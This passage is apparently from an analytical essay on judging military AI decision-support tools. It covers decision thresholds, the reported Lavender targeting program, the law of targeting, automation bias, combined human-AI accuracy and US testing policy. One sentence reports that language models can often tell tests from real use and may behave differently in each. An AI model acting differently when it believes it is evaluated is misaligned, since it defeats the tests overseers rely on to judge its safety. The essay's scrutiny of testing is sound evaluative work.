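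The enemy is harder to reproduce. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said in November 2026 that the fog of war is "not something we really know how to incorporate" into wargames (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He hopes that AI versions of commanders and operators will help, and the Air Force plans to use AI on both sides. Niewood also warned that adversaries may think differently. If the same language model plays both sides, the simulated enemy may do roughly what the planning software expects, which would make the software look better than it is. Human opponents who want badly to win and are free to choose their own moves would be a more demanding test. China has fought no major war recently, so there is little evidence for checking simulations of its commanders.

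Users may also behave differently when their lives depend on the advice. DASH put its participants under time pressure but not in physical danger. The War Zone describes earlier tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that put AI assistants in fighter cockpits. At least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Another frightened or exhausted user might instead accept whatever the assistant advised. An office exercise can't show which reaction would be more common in war.

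The software may also behave differently in tests than in war, since some language models can distinguish tests from real use much better than chance (Needham et al., *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025).

Bad results in exercises often carry over to war better than good ones. Software that fails to account for clouds when it has clean data and a predictable enemy is unlikely to account for them in a real campaign, so exercises are a cheap way to find faults and reject poor tools. The test still has to resemble the intended use, because the assistant that distracted CAE's employees might have helped experienced officers with a harder task.

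An army can check how well its exercises predict war by writing down the predictions beforehand. If the exercises imply that 80% of resupply convoys planned with the software will arrive on time, and only 62 of the first 100 do, the exercises left out something important. If 79 arrive on time, the army has some reason to rely on the exercises for convoys, but very little for amphibious landings.

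## What success rate would be high enough to act on?

Suppose the exercises were realistic, the scoring was honest and the record was long enough, so that a commander has good reason to believe a plan has a 90% chance of working. He still has to decide whether 90% is enough. That depends on what he gains if the plan works, what he loses if it fails, and what else he could do.

### Weighing the gain against the loss

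Let p be the probability that the plan succeeds, B the gain from success and L the loss from failure, with both measured against holding back. On average, acting is worth

p × B − (1 − p) × L

and holding back is worth zero. Acting is therefore better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to

p > L / (B + L)

| Loss from failure, compared with gain from success | Act if the probability of success is above |
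|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 20% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times as large | 90% |
| 99 times as large | 99% |
| 999 times as large | 99.9% |

The success rate needed depends on how much harm a failure would do. Sending a cheap drone to look behind a ridge is worthwhile even if it will probably find nothing, but bombing a building that might be a hospital requires near certainty that it isn't one.

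Holding back can also do harm. If the enemy will overrun a surrounded platoon by morning, a failed rescue would lose the rescuers, but the platoon would have been lost anyway. A successful rescue would save the whole platoon, so a 30% chance of success might be enough.

When the commander has to choose one of two plans with equal stakes, the plan with the better chance of success is the better choice, even if that chance is below the threshold. The average difference in value between the plans is (p₁ − p₂) × (B + L), which is positive whenever p₁ is greater than p₂.

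The plan that is more likely to work may be the worse choice if it loses more when it fails. Suppose two plans would each gain 10 units if they worked. One works 90% of the time but loses 50 units when it fails, so it is worth 9 − 5 = 4 units on average. The other works 70% of the time but loses 5 units when it fails, so it is worth 7 − 1.5 = 5.5. Software that ranked plans by probability of success alone would rank the worse plan first.

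A commander may also be able to check targets before attacking. Suppose software marks 100 targets, of which 90 are real and 10 are mistakes. Checking them takes an hour, in which 18 of the real targets escape, but it catches 8 of the mistakes. Count each correct strike as 1 point. If a mistaken strike is 9 times as bad as a correct one is good, attacking at once is worth 90 − 90 = 0 and checking first is worth 72 − 18 = 54. If a mistaken strike is only as bad as a correct one is good, attacking at once is worth 90 − 10 = 80 and checking first is worth 72 − 2 = 70. With these figures, attacking at once is better only if a mistaken strike is less than 2.25 times as bad as a correct one is good.

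The rule depends on the probability that this plan will succeed on this day, which may differ from the observed success rate. Suppose software has succeeded 45 times in 50. An analyst who began by treating every success rate as equally likely would put the chance of success next time at 46/52, or about 88%. If the threshold is 90%, the commander should hold back even though the observed success rate is exactly 90%.

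Nobody can measure a destroyed radar and a dead child in the same units, and reasonable people will disagree about L by a factor of ten or more. Leaving L unstated doesn't remove that disagreement, and the rule can be used in reverse to work out what a chosen success rate implies about L. An officer who is willing to act at 90% is treating failure as at most nine times as bad as success is good. If he would be ashamed to defend that ratio, 90% is too low.

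### Rival standards

Armies rarely put numbers on gains and losses, so people propose simpler standards. A popular one is that officers should do better with the software than without it. The best argument for this standard is that the war will continue while the army waits for better software. If officers succeed in 80 of 100 operations on their own and would succeed in 85 with the software, an army that waits for a 95% success rate gives up five successes in every 100 operations.

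Approving software because it makes errors less often than officers do assumes that the army would carry out the same operations either way, but faster software lets it carry out more. Officers who hit the wrong target in 2% of 100 strikes make two mistakes. If software halves the error rate but the army then carries out 1,000 strikes, it makes ten. An army with careless officers could also use this standard to approve error-prone software.

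Others want an absolute limit on grave harms, such as no more than one mistaken attack on a civilian building in 10,000 strikes, whatever the benefits. The case for a limit is strongest when the people at risk don't share in the benefits. A family living near a radar site gains nothing from its destruction, and it is hard to see why a larger benefit to the attacker should justify a greater risk to their lives. A fixed limit is also harder to argue away in wartime, when an officer under pressure can easily find a reason to treat a target as especially important.

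A limit on software alone, however, may leave a worse decision-maker in place. If officers make this mistake once in 1,000 strikes and the software makes it once in 5,000, the limit bans the software but lets the officers continue. The best reply is to apply the limit to the strikes instead of the tool. If neither the officers nor the software can meet it, the army should not carry out strikes of that kind. The problem of proof is harder to answer, since showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 strikes without such a mistake.

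A cap on total expected harm is less misleading than a minimum success rate, because even a high rate allows many errors when there are many targets. Software that is right 99% of the time would make about 130 errors over the 13,000 targets that US forces hit in Iran.

| Share of strikes on correct targets | Expected errors in 13,000 strikes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1,300 |
| 99% | 130 |
| 99.9% | 13 |
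| 99.99% | 1.3 |

An army that wanted no more than ten expected errors in a campaign of that size would need a success rate of about 99.92%. If software lets an army strike ten times as many targets, the error rate has to fall by 90% to keep the number of errors the same.

A cap forbids the next strike once an army has used up its allowance, even if that strike is safer and more valuable than any of the earlier ones. Officers might also come to see the allowance as a number of mistakes they are entitled to make. The right cap presumably depends on the war, since a country fighting off an invasion can justify more risk than one bombing an enemy a thousand miles away.

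Comparing the software with officers is a good way to decide who should choose the targets, provided that the number and kind of targets stay the same. But the decision that fast software changes most is how many targets to strike, and the comparison is a poor guide to that. The cap is more useful for that decision, even if it is only a rough figure at which a headquarters stops to review what it is doing.

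### Failures of different sizes

So far, every failure has had the same cost. In reality one failed strike leaves a crater in an empty field and another kills a wedding party, and the average success rate counts both as one failure. If there are several kinds of failure, the rule becomes: act if

p × B > the sum, over every kind of failure, of its probability × its loss

Suppose a plan has a 95% chance of gaining 5 units, a 4.9% chance of an ordinary failure that loses 1 unit, and a 0.1% chance of sinking a neutral country's warship, which loses 10,000 units. The expected gain is 4.75 units, and the expected loss is 0.049 + 10, or about 10.05 units. The commander should reject the plan despite its 95% success rate, almost entirely because of an outcome with a 1-in-1,000 chance.

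He would probably not learn of this danger from a normal record. The chance that 300 such operations include no sunken warship is about 74%, so most armies that run that many would see only successes and a few empty fields. Information about severe failures has to come from another source, such as an analyst who asks what the worst thing the software could mistake for a target is.

### Knowing which cases are doubtful

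Suppose two systems each recommend 1,000 strikes and are right 90% of the time. The first assigns every strike a 90% chance of being right. The second assigns 800 strikes a 98% chance and the other 200 a 58% chance, and it is right on 784 of the 800 and 116 of the 200.

Both systems are calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often they are right. But the system that separates its doubtful cases is much more useful if an error is nine times as bad as a correct strike is good. The threshold for acting is then 90%, and acting on all 1,000 cases gains nothing, because the 100 errors, each counting nine times, cancel the 900 correct strikes. With the system that separates its doubtful cases, the commander can act on the 800 confident ones, for a net gain of 784 − 16 × 9 = 640, and send the other 200 to analysts. If errors and correct strikes had equal weight, he would act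 on all 1,000 with either system, and separating the doubtful cases would not help.

A standard way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. The system that gives 90% to everything scores 0.09, and the one that separates its doubtful cases scores about 0.064.

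Probabilities that don't match reality can be worse than none. The Air Force's experimental targeting system was right 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence, which would give it a Brier score of 0.61 (lower is better). A system with no information that always reported 50% would score 0.25.

Even good calibration has to be checked again in the conditions of use, because confidence estimates that were accurate in clear weather may be inaccurate in smoke. Many programs also display a score that only ranks cases and is not a probability, so a score of 80 out of 100 need not mean that the program is right in 80% of such cases.

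### Lavender's 90%

The best-known report of an army applying an accuracy threshold in war concerns Lavender, an Israeli program used in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said the program analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

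Lavender learned what to look for from data on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar program and lists things that might raise a person's rating, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks that Lavender, or a program built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning". This method starts with some people the army believes are militants and a much larger group about whom it knows nothing, then looks for people in the larger group who resemble those in the first. Human Rights Watch objects that this involves a great deal of guesswork when the larger group is a whole population. That is a good reason to check the results against a random sample, as the army reportedly did.

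About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff manually checked several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it was right about affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. The army, which had until then used Lavender as an auxiliary tool, approved its sweeping use. Officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind a junior target. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people, so if the 90% rate held for all of them, about 3,700 people with no such affiliation were marked, though not necessarily killed.

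The test was respectable in some ways. The sample was random, and with several hundred people, the margin of error would be only a few percentage points. The staff also counted false alarms, which is what matters for a list of targets. A program that finds 90% of the militants could still produce a far less accurate list. Suppose 30,000 of the 2.3 million residents were militants, and a program found 90% of them while wrongly marking only 1% of everyone else. It would mark 27,000 militants and 22,700 other people, so nearly half of its targets would be mistakes.

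But the check measured affiliation with Hamas, a much broader category than people the army may lawfully kill, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 that the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same broad definition, they would have counted a rescue worker on the Hamas payroll as a correct result. And if they relied on the same intercepts as the software, they could have repeated its mistakes.

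The 90% accuracy figure also applied to a particular cut-off, and the cut-off changed. One officer said that on days without enough targets they attacked people with lower ratings, and that a broader definition of an operative brought in police and civil defence staff. Suppose 90% of the 1,000 people with the highest ratings are militants, but only 60% of the next 1,000 are. Lowering the cut-off to include both groups reduces the list's accuracy from 90% to 75%. Even with a fixed cut-off, someone who barely reaches it is less likely to be a militant than the average person on the list. The threshold rule should apply to that person's own probability of being a militant, rather than to the list's average.

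The check also did not cover what happened after a target was identified. Militants gave their phones to sons or brothers, and some targets were not at home when the bomb fell. Above all, the check did not count the other people in the house. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior operative. Suppose, for illustration, that each strike killed three bystanders. A hundred strikes at 90% accuracy would kill 90 operatives, 10 wrongly identified men and 300 bystanders. Perfect identification would reduce non-operative deaths only from 310 to 300.

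The Israeli military rejects most of this account. It told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the program as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said that analysts must independently verify each target and that officers weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. It also denied having any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

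The claim about prediction is hard to reconcile with Israeli officers' public statements. In a 2023 lecture, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described a machine that rated people by their resemblance to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He also insisted that humans make the final decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

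The claim about verification is harder to assess. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. That would make the commanders more responsible for the results, and it doesn't contradict the reported 90%. The Israeli news site Ynet repeated that figure from The Guardian, which got it from the same six officers, so this is not separate confirmation. The London defence institute RUSI concludes in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully test the claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

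If the officers' account is right, the army had reasons for relying on the system. One senior officer said he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He was comparing the system with the people who would otherwise choose targets, and grief and anger probably did make them worse at it. But that comparison requires a figure for how often analysts were right under the older, slower procedure, and the officers gave none.

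Another officer defended the lack of checking by saying that junior militants were not worth the time. Under the threshold rule, however, the army needs to be more certain when the target is worth less. If killing the wrong man is 9 times as bad as killing a senior commander is good, the army needs to be 90% sure. If a junior fighter is worth a quarter as much, the loss is 36 times the gain and the army needs to be about 97% sure. A shortage of analysts is a real constraint, but it is at least as good a reason to leave a minor target alone as to bomb him unchecked.

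### What the law requires

The law of armed conflict requires commanders to direct attacks only at military objectives, which include enemy fighters and objects that contribute to the enemy's military action. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker who is in doubt to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house, school or other normally civilian building is not being used for military action. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

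Read literally, this would forbid almost every attack, because there is almost always some doubt. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that states have never behaved that way and that a commander may sometimes attack despite some doubt. The protocol does not specify how much doubt is too much, and Schmitt and Schauss decline to set a level, leaving the judgement to the "reasonable" commander in the circumstances. They use formulas to show how the considerations are related, but warn readers not to calculate an answer from them.

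Governments have expressed how certain an attacker must be in words rather than percentages. American troops invading Iraq in 2003 carried a card that required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. The Obama administration required "near certainty" for drone strikes away from recognised battlefields. The Pentagon revised its law of war manual in 2023, and its general counsel said commanders may still act quickly on good-faith assessments of the information they have, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. It also matters what the commander has to be certain about. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* distinguishes certainty that a particular man is in the building from certainty that the people there are lawful targets. If everyone present is an enemy fighter, the law does not require the attacker to know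 who each of them is.

A commander must do what is feasible to verify a target and reduce harm to civilians, and he may not attack even a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage he anticipates. The IDF points out that this judgement depends on what he knew before the strike, not on how it turned out. A record of outcomes is therefore a poor measure of legality, since a reckless strike can happen to hit a military target, and civilians nobody could have seen can die in a careful, lawful one.

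The threshold rule resembles the law in weighing advantage against harm, but it would permit some attacks that the law forbids. If the gain from killing an enemy leader were 99 times the loss from killing an innocent man, the rule would permit an attack on someone who was only 2% likely to be the leader. The law does not let a commander attack a person who is almost certainly a civilian, however much killing the leader would gain.

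The law also applies to each target, not to the average. +972's sources said that officers accepted errors because the machine was statistically reliable. Human Rights Watch objects that a suspicion score reverses the presumption of civilian status, since it counts against people who have done nothing unlawful. A defender could fairly answer that all evidence is statistical in the end, and that an analyst who trusts an informant also relies on a track record. But the analyst can also read the file on the individual target. If the file shows that the man drives an ambulance, he is not a lawful target just because 90% of the people on the list are militants, and a commander who could have checked the file and didn't has not done what was feasible.

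None of these rules about doubt would have helped much in Minab, where everyone who reviewed the school was confident it was a military building.

### How people respond to advice

Whether officers open the file depends partly on how they react to a machine's advice. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Rejecting correct advice is also dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

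Horowitz and Kahn tested both reactions on 9,000 adults in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants saw an aeroplane for a few seconds and had to decide from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers told participants that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

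People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make officers worse at using AI if it raised their confidence without teaching them much.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. The cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4% of trials, and the comparison group in 45.1%.

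The analysis behind these percentages was supposed to include only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, but it probably also includes trials in which the AI agreed. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each and got AI advice in about four-ninths of them. That makes about 524 trials with advice, close to the published total of 516. If agreeing trials were included, the 45% includes many cadets who were right the first time and had no reason to switch, so it is weak evidence that they distrusted the AI.

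The finding about wrong advice is better supported. Looking only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Cadets also switched more often when the adviser had been tested (8.5% of cases) than when it had not (4.6%). For the public, testing made almost no difference.

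Military training may protect people from automation bias, but the cadets also differed from the public in other ways. They answered three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar, and more of them studied science or engineering. They also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about the same as guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from an adviser he believes has been thoroughly tested. The cadets were students identifying aeroplanes in a 12-minute survey for a few bonus points, so the result may not hold for a tired officer several weeks into a war.

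### When an aid is worse than none

Advice can be so unreliable that people do better without it. *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined 35 comparisons from 20 studies of aids that detect or diagnose something, such as alarms. Performance rose steadily with the aid's reliability, and when reliability was below about 70%, people on average did worse with the aid than without it.

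An aid that is right 60% of the time can hurt performance because people spend attention on it and follow it when they shouldn't. In principle, it couldn't hurt someone who knew exactly how far to trust it, because he could always ignore it. The CAE employees who investigated fewer threats when they had a planning assistant may have had the same problem, even though its advice was mostly credible.

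The 70% figure is an average over laboratory tasks, and it shouldn't serve as a pass mark for planning software. The break-even point must depend on how well people do alone. An expert who is right 95% of the time could become much less accurate by listening to an aid that is right 80% of the time, while a beginner could improve. An aid just above 70% isn't necessarily good enough to act on either, since the threshold for acting depends on the stakes. The figure is most useful as a warning that, contrary to common belief, a bad tool can do harm even when a human makes the decision.

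High reliability can make people less likely to catch an aid's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If software has been right 200 times in a row, an officer has little reason to check the next recommendation closely, so he is likely to miss a mistake when it comes.

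### The success rate of people and software together

An army that fields decision-support software gets the combined performance of the software and the people who use it, and this can be better or worse than either alone. Suppose one system recommends a good plan 90% of the time. Its users accept 98% of the good plans, but because it is usually right they notice and fix only 10% of the bad ones. If every good plan they reject leads to failure, their success rate is

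0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 89.2%

Another system is right only 85% of the time but flags its doubtful plans. Its users accept 97% of the good ones and fix 60% of the bad ones:

0.85 × 0.97 + 0.15 × 0.60 ≈ 91.5%

A test of the software alone, like the one behind the Air Force's 97% viability score, would choose the wrong system.

Adding a human does not guarantee better decisions. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the people, and to do worse when it was the AI, presumably because people who are worse than the software are also bad at judging when to overrule it. Few of these experiments resembled war, but they are evidence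 against assuming that a human in the loop will remove the software's errors.

The dispute over Lavender is largely about this combined rate. Suppose the software marks 100 people, 10 of them by mistake. If analysts examine each case properly, as the IDF says they must, they might catch 8 of the mistakes and wrongly drop 2 of the other 90 people. The army would then attack 90 people, of whom 88, or 98%, were correctly identified. If the analysts only confirm that the target is a man, the rate stays close to 90%, even though the software and its test result are the same.

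The combined success rate of staff and AI holds only for the conditions in which the army measured it. If staff had an hour for each target during the trial but have 20 seconds in the war, the rate from the trial does not apply.

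## What do armed forces require before fielding, and what can supplement a track record?

No American rule appears to require a particular success rate from software that advises commanders. The fullest official guidance is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for the government teams that test AI systems during development. It calls for a great deal of evidence, of which successful outcomes are only a part.

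### What American testers ask for

The guidebook has four steps, each with its own questions.

| Step | Examples of what testers ask |
|---|---|
| Data | Do the data cover the conditions the system will meet? Could someone have tampered with them? |
| Model | Do small changes in the input cause large changes in the output? |
| Whole system | How much worse is its worst behaviour than its average? Will people use it correctly? |
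| Fielded system | Is anyone tracking whether its performance gets worse? |

None of the questions includes a required success rate. For software that sorts objects into classes, for example, testers ask whether its accuracy is consistent with the mission, and each programme has to decide what that means. This is reasonable, since the stakes differ, but a programme can choose the wrong measure. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical weapons detector. If the contract rewards the company only for catching attacks, training will push the software towards false alarms, possibly until it is unusable.

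The guidebook treats average results as weak evidence because testers can't infer how a machine-learning system will behave in conditions between those they tested. Engineers who test an aircraft at several speeds can estimate how it will fly at the speeds in between. They also know from physics where those estimates will fail, such as near the speed of sound. No comparable theory predicts where a machine-learning system's behavior will suddenly change. Testers therefore need to search for its worst failures separately from measuring its average performance, using the result of each test to choose the next one.

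The guidebook's discussion of people working with AI says that "outcomes of testing alone will be insufficient" because tests cover too few situations. Testers must also check whether the system made its decisions for valid reasons, which requires built-in instruments that record what influenced each decision. This guidance is about tests, but the same reasoning applies to a combat record, which also covers only some of the situations a commander may face.

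### Software that only advises

The guidebook has no separate section on decision support. The closest is the section on human-machine teaming, which says that measures of how well people and machines work together are still incomplete. It recommends checking whether users' trust matches the system's performance, and testing user training with ordinary soldiers instead of engineers or hand-picked "golden" crews.

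The guidebook also leaves most coverage of generative AI to future editions and describes its testing as still at an early stage. A year after the guidebook came out, US forces were using a generative model, Claude, to help rank targets in Iran.

The strictest American rules are in Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They must see plans for tests that are realistic, cover possible enemy action, and are thorough enough given the harm a mistaken attack could do. Software that leaves the decision to a human is not an autonomous weapon, so it may not need these reviews, although the guidebook describes them as mandatory for AI-enabled systems in general. The distinction between such software and an autonomous weapon matters less in practice if the human has 20 seconds to decide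 and approves nearly everything.

The principles of responsible use that NATO adopted in 2021 are no more specific about numbers. They call for well-defined uses, with testing and assurance throughout a system's life. Britain's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, makes a senior officer in each defence organisation responsible for overseeing its AI. An older British standard, Defence Standard 00-56, is more demanding in one respect, because it requires contractors to present a reasoned argument that a system is safe for a stated use, along with the test results.

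### Faster adoption and fewer testers

The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) adopted a new AI strategy in January 2026. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in statute.

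The strategy also tells officials to arrange with AI companies for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion in future purchases. It does not order commanders to use every new model within a month, but it gives companies and officials a strong reason to keep testing short.

The board can't waive testing that the law requires. Congress created an independent office for operational testing in 1983, after scandals that included M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. The office oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. In May 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the office had 94 staff before the order and would keep 30 civilians, 15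 military personnel and one senior leader.

Hegseth said the office did redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior officials said the cuts might speed up fielding, but at the risk of losing critical independent oversight.

The government auditors who examined the Patriot's record have since looked at the effects of the cuts. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the cuts streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. The remaining staff said they had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Much of this evidence comes from the staff, who might want the cuts reversed.

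But the numbers do support them. A letter to Hegseth from members of the two Armed Services Committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites the auditors' full report. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the list of programmes from 265 to 173, so the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to almost six. The letter also says that by the end of July 2026 the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Outsiders would need reports like these to check a military system's record.

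The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, makes assurance one of four pillars of policy, alongside rapid adoption. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Officials had until September 3 to produce a plan that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money, and until October 3 to submit standard test methods and a strategy for managing AI risks.

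One clause requires the department to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This could make track records more useful, because an unannounced update would mix the results of two different systems in one record.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, criticize the memorandum for requiring the deployment of new models within a month and for not saying which office is responsible for assurance. The first criticism fits the January strategy better, because the memorandum calls for "rapid onboarding" without a 30-day limit. The second is partly right, because the memorandum directs the Secretary of War and the intelligence chiefs to write the test methods but puts no single office in charge of ensuring that systems pass.

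### Does use in war produce evidence?

Supporters of fast fielding argue that people also die because of delays. If software would save ten soldiers a month, a six-month test would mean 60 preventable deaths, and nobody could identify which soldiers the software would have saved. Hegseth made a similar point when he said that barriers such as testing rules are now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", as reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. AI models also improve so quickly that one might be out of date by the time it finished a year of tests.

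They also argue that armies learn by using systems. The January strategy says "we must weaponize learning speed", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. No exercise can reproduce a real enemy, so on this view software is best tested in war.

Kane and Chaudhry agree with some of this, calling the removal of old barriers necessary and long overdue. But they object that the Pentagon went from one AI company on its most highly classified networks to eight without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate the models. They cite a 2025 benchmark in which leading models hallucinated on 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Those models are now old, and short factual questions are not much like target files, but the wide range is a good reason to test each model on the job it will do. Kane and Chaudhry also think haste could backfire,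 because officers who keep running into faults nobody warned them about will stop using the software.

CNAS makes a more practical argument for testing early in development, when mistakes cost least to fix. It wants contracts to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers don't miss any. But it also wants the safety rules for testing to reflect the lower risk to human life when a system has no crew, which could make testing quicker.

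The two sides disagree about whether using software in war produces evidence that an army can act on. Suppose a war lasts 24 months, and a piece of software has a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad. If good, it would save 10 lives a month. If bad, it would cause 20 or 40 extra deaths a month.

| Policy | Expected lives saved if bad software costs 20 a month | If it costs 40 a month |
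|---|---|---|
| Field now, never find out | 24 | −120 |
| Field now, find out after 3 months, keep it if good | 150 | 132 |
| Test for 3 months, field it if good | 147 | 147 |

The order of fielding and testing makes fairly little difference in this example. Finding out whether the software is good matters most. The example assumes that both the test and the war show this within three months, but it may be that neither does.

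Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, made the same point when he warned about failing to check results afterwards. Without that check, an army could miss that software which passed every test beforehand is making operations worse, or that software it rushed into use is making them better.

The Iran campaign is not encouraging, because there is still no published success rate for Maven. The January strategy requires monthly figures for its main AI projects, but the ones Holland & Knight describes measure how fast the department deploys software and completes operational cycles. The strategy also requires the department's components to hand over catalogues of their data within 30 days (Department of War, 2026). These catalogues might help an analyst find the logs, if any were kept.

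Supporters of rapid fielding are right that war can provide evidence that no exercise can, at least for frequent tasks whose results someone can check. But there is little public sign that the Pentagon has arranged to collect that evidence. Rapid updates also make a track record harder to build, because each new model needs at least part of a new one.

### Checking the data

An army can check the data that software relies on without waiting for outcomes. It could draw 300 entries at random from its target database and compare each with recent imagery. If all 300 are correct, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the database is wrong. In a large database, 1% is still many errors, so checkers should also examine the entries most likely to be wrong or to do harm, such as old entries and those near homes.

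The guidebook's questions about data mostly concern the data that developers use to train and test a model. An audit of that data would not have found the stale entry for the school in Minab, which was in a working database, so commanders need audits of working databases as well.

A clean audit doesn't show what the software does with the data. It also can't reveal a mistake that appears in both the database and the images the checkers use, such as one caused by a convincing decoy.

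### Testing one function at a time

Planning software may summarise reports, locate friendly units, calculate fuel and travel times, forecast the enemy's reaction and rank options. Testers know the right answers to fuel calculations and can run thousands overnight. When the software fails one of these tests, they also know which part to fix, which they would rarely learn from a lost battle.

Nobody knows the right answer when the software ranks battle plans. For such cases, the guidebook suggests metamorphic testing, which checks how the output changes when the input changes. If testers double the number of defenders on a hill, the forecast chance of taking it should not rise. If they only rename the hill, the plan should stay the same. Failing either test reveals a fault, but software that gave every plan a 50% chance of success would pass both, so passing shows only that the software is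 consistent.

Parts that work separately can still fail together. Suppose one program summarises intelligence reports and leaves out the word "unconfirmed", and another treats everything in the summary as fact. Each might pass its own test. The guidebook recommends adding AI components to a system gradually and retesting the system after each addition.

It also describes a safeguard called runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks for inputs unlike those in training and switches to a simpler, more dependable program when it finds them. In decision support, the fallback could be to show no recommendation and let the staff plan as they did before they had the software. The monitor needs testing too, because if it misses unfamiliar situations, officers may trust the software heavily where it is least reliable.

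### Putting the evidence into an argument

All these results are easier to judge if someone states what they are supposed to prove. An assurance case does this by starting with a claim about a particular use, dividing it into smaller claims, and giving the evidence for each. For a strike-planning tool, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to recommend munitions for attacks on isolated radar sites. That would depend on at least five other claims:

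- The target data are current.
- The software chooses suitable munitions.
- Officers notice most of its mistakes.
- The tests resemble the conditions of use.
- Someone will detect any decline in performance.

A long list of successful strikes supports the claim about munitions but perhaps not the claim about officers, because they may never have faced a bad recommendation.

The structure also shows how doubts add up. If each of the five claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%, and these percentages are usually somebody's opinion. An argument may therefore be too weak for a dangerous use even if every part looks solid.

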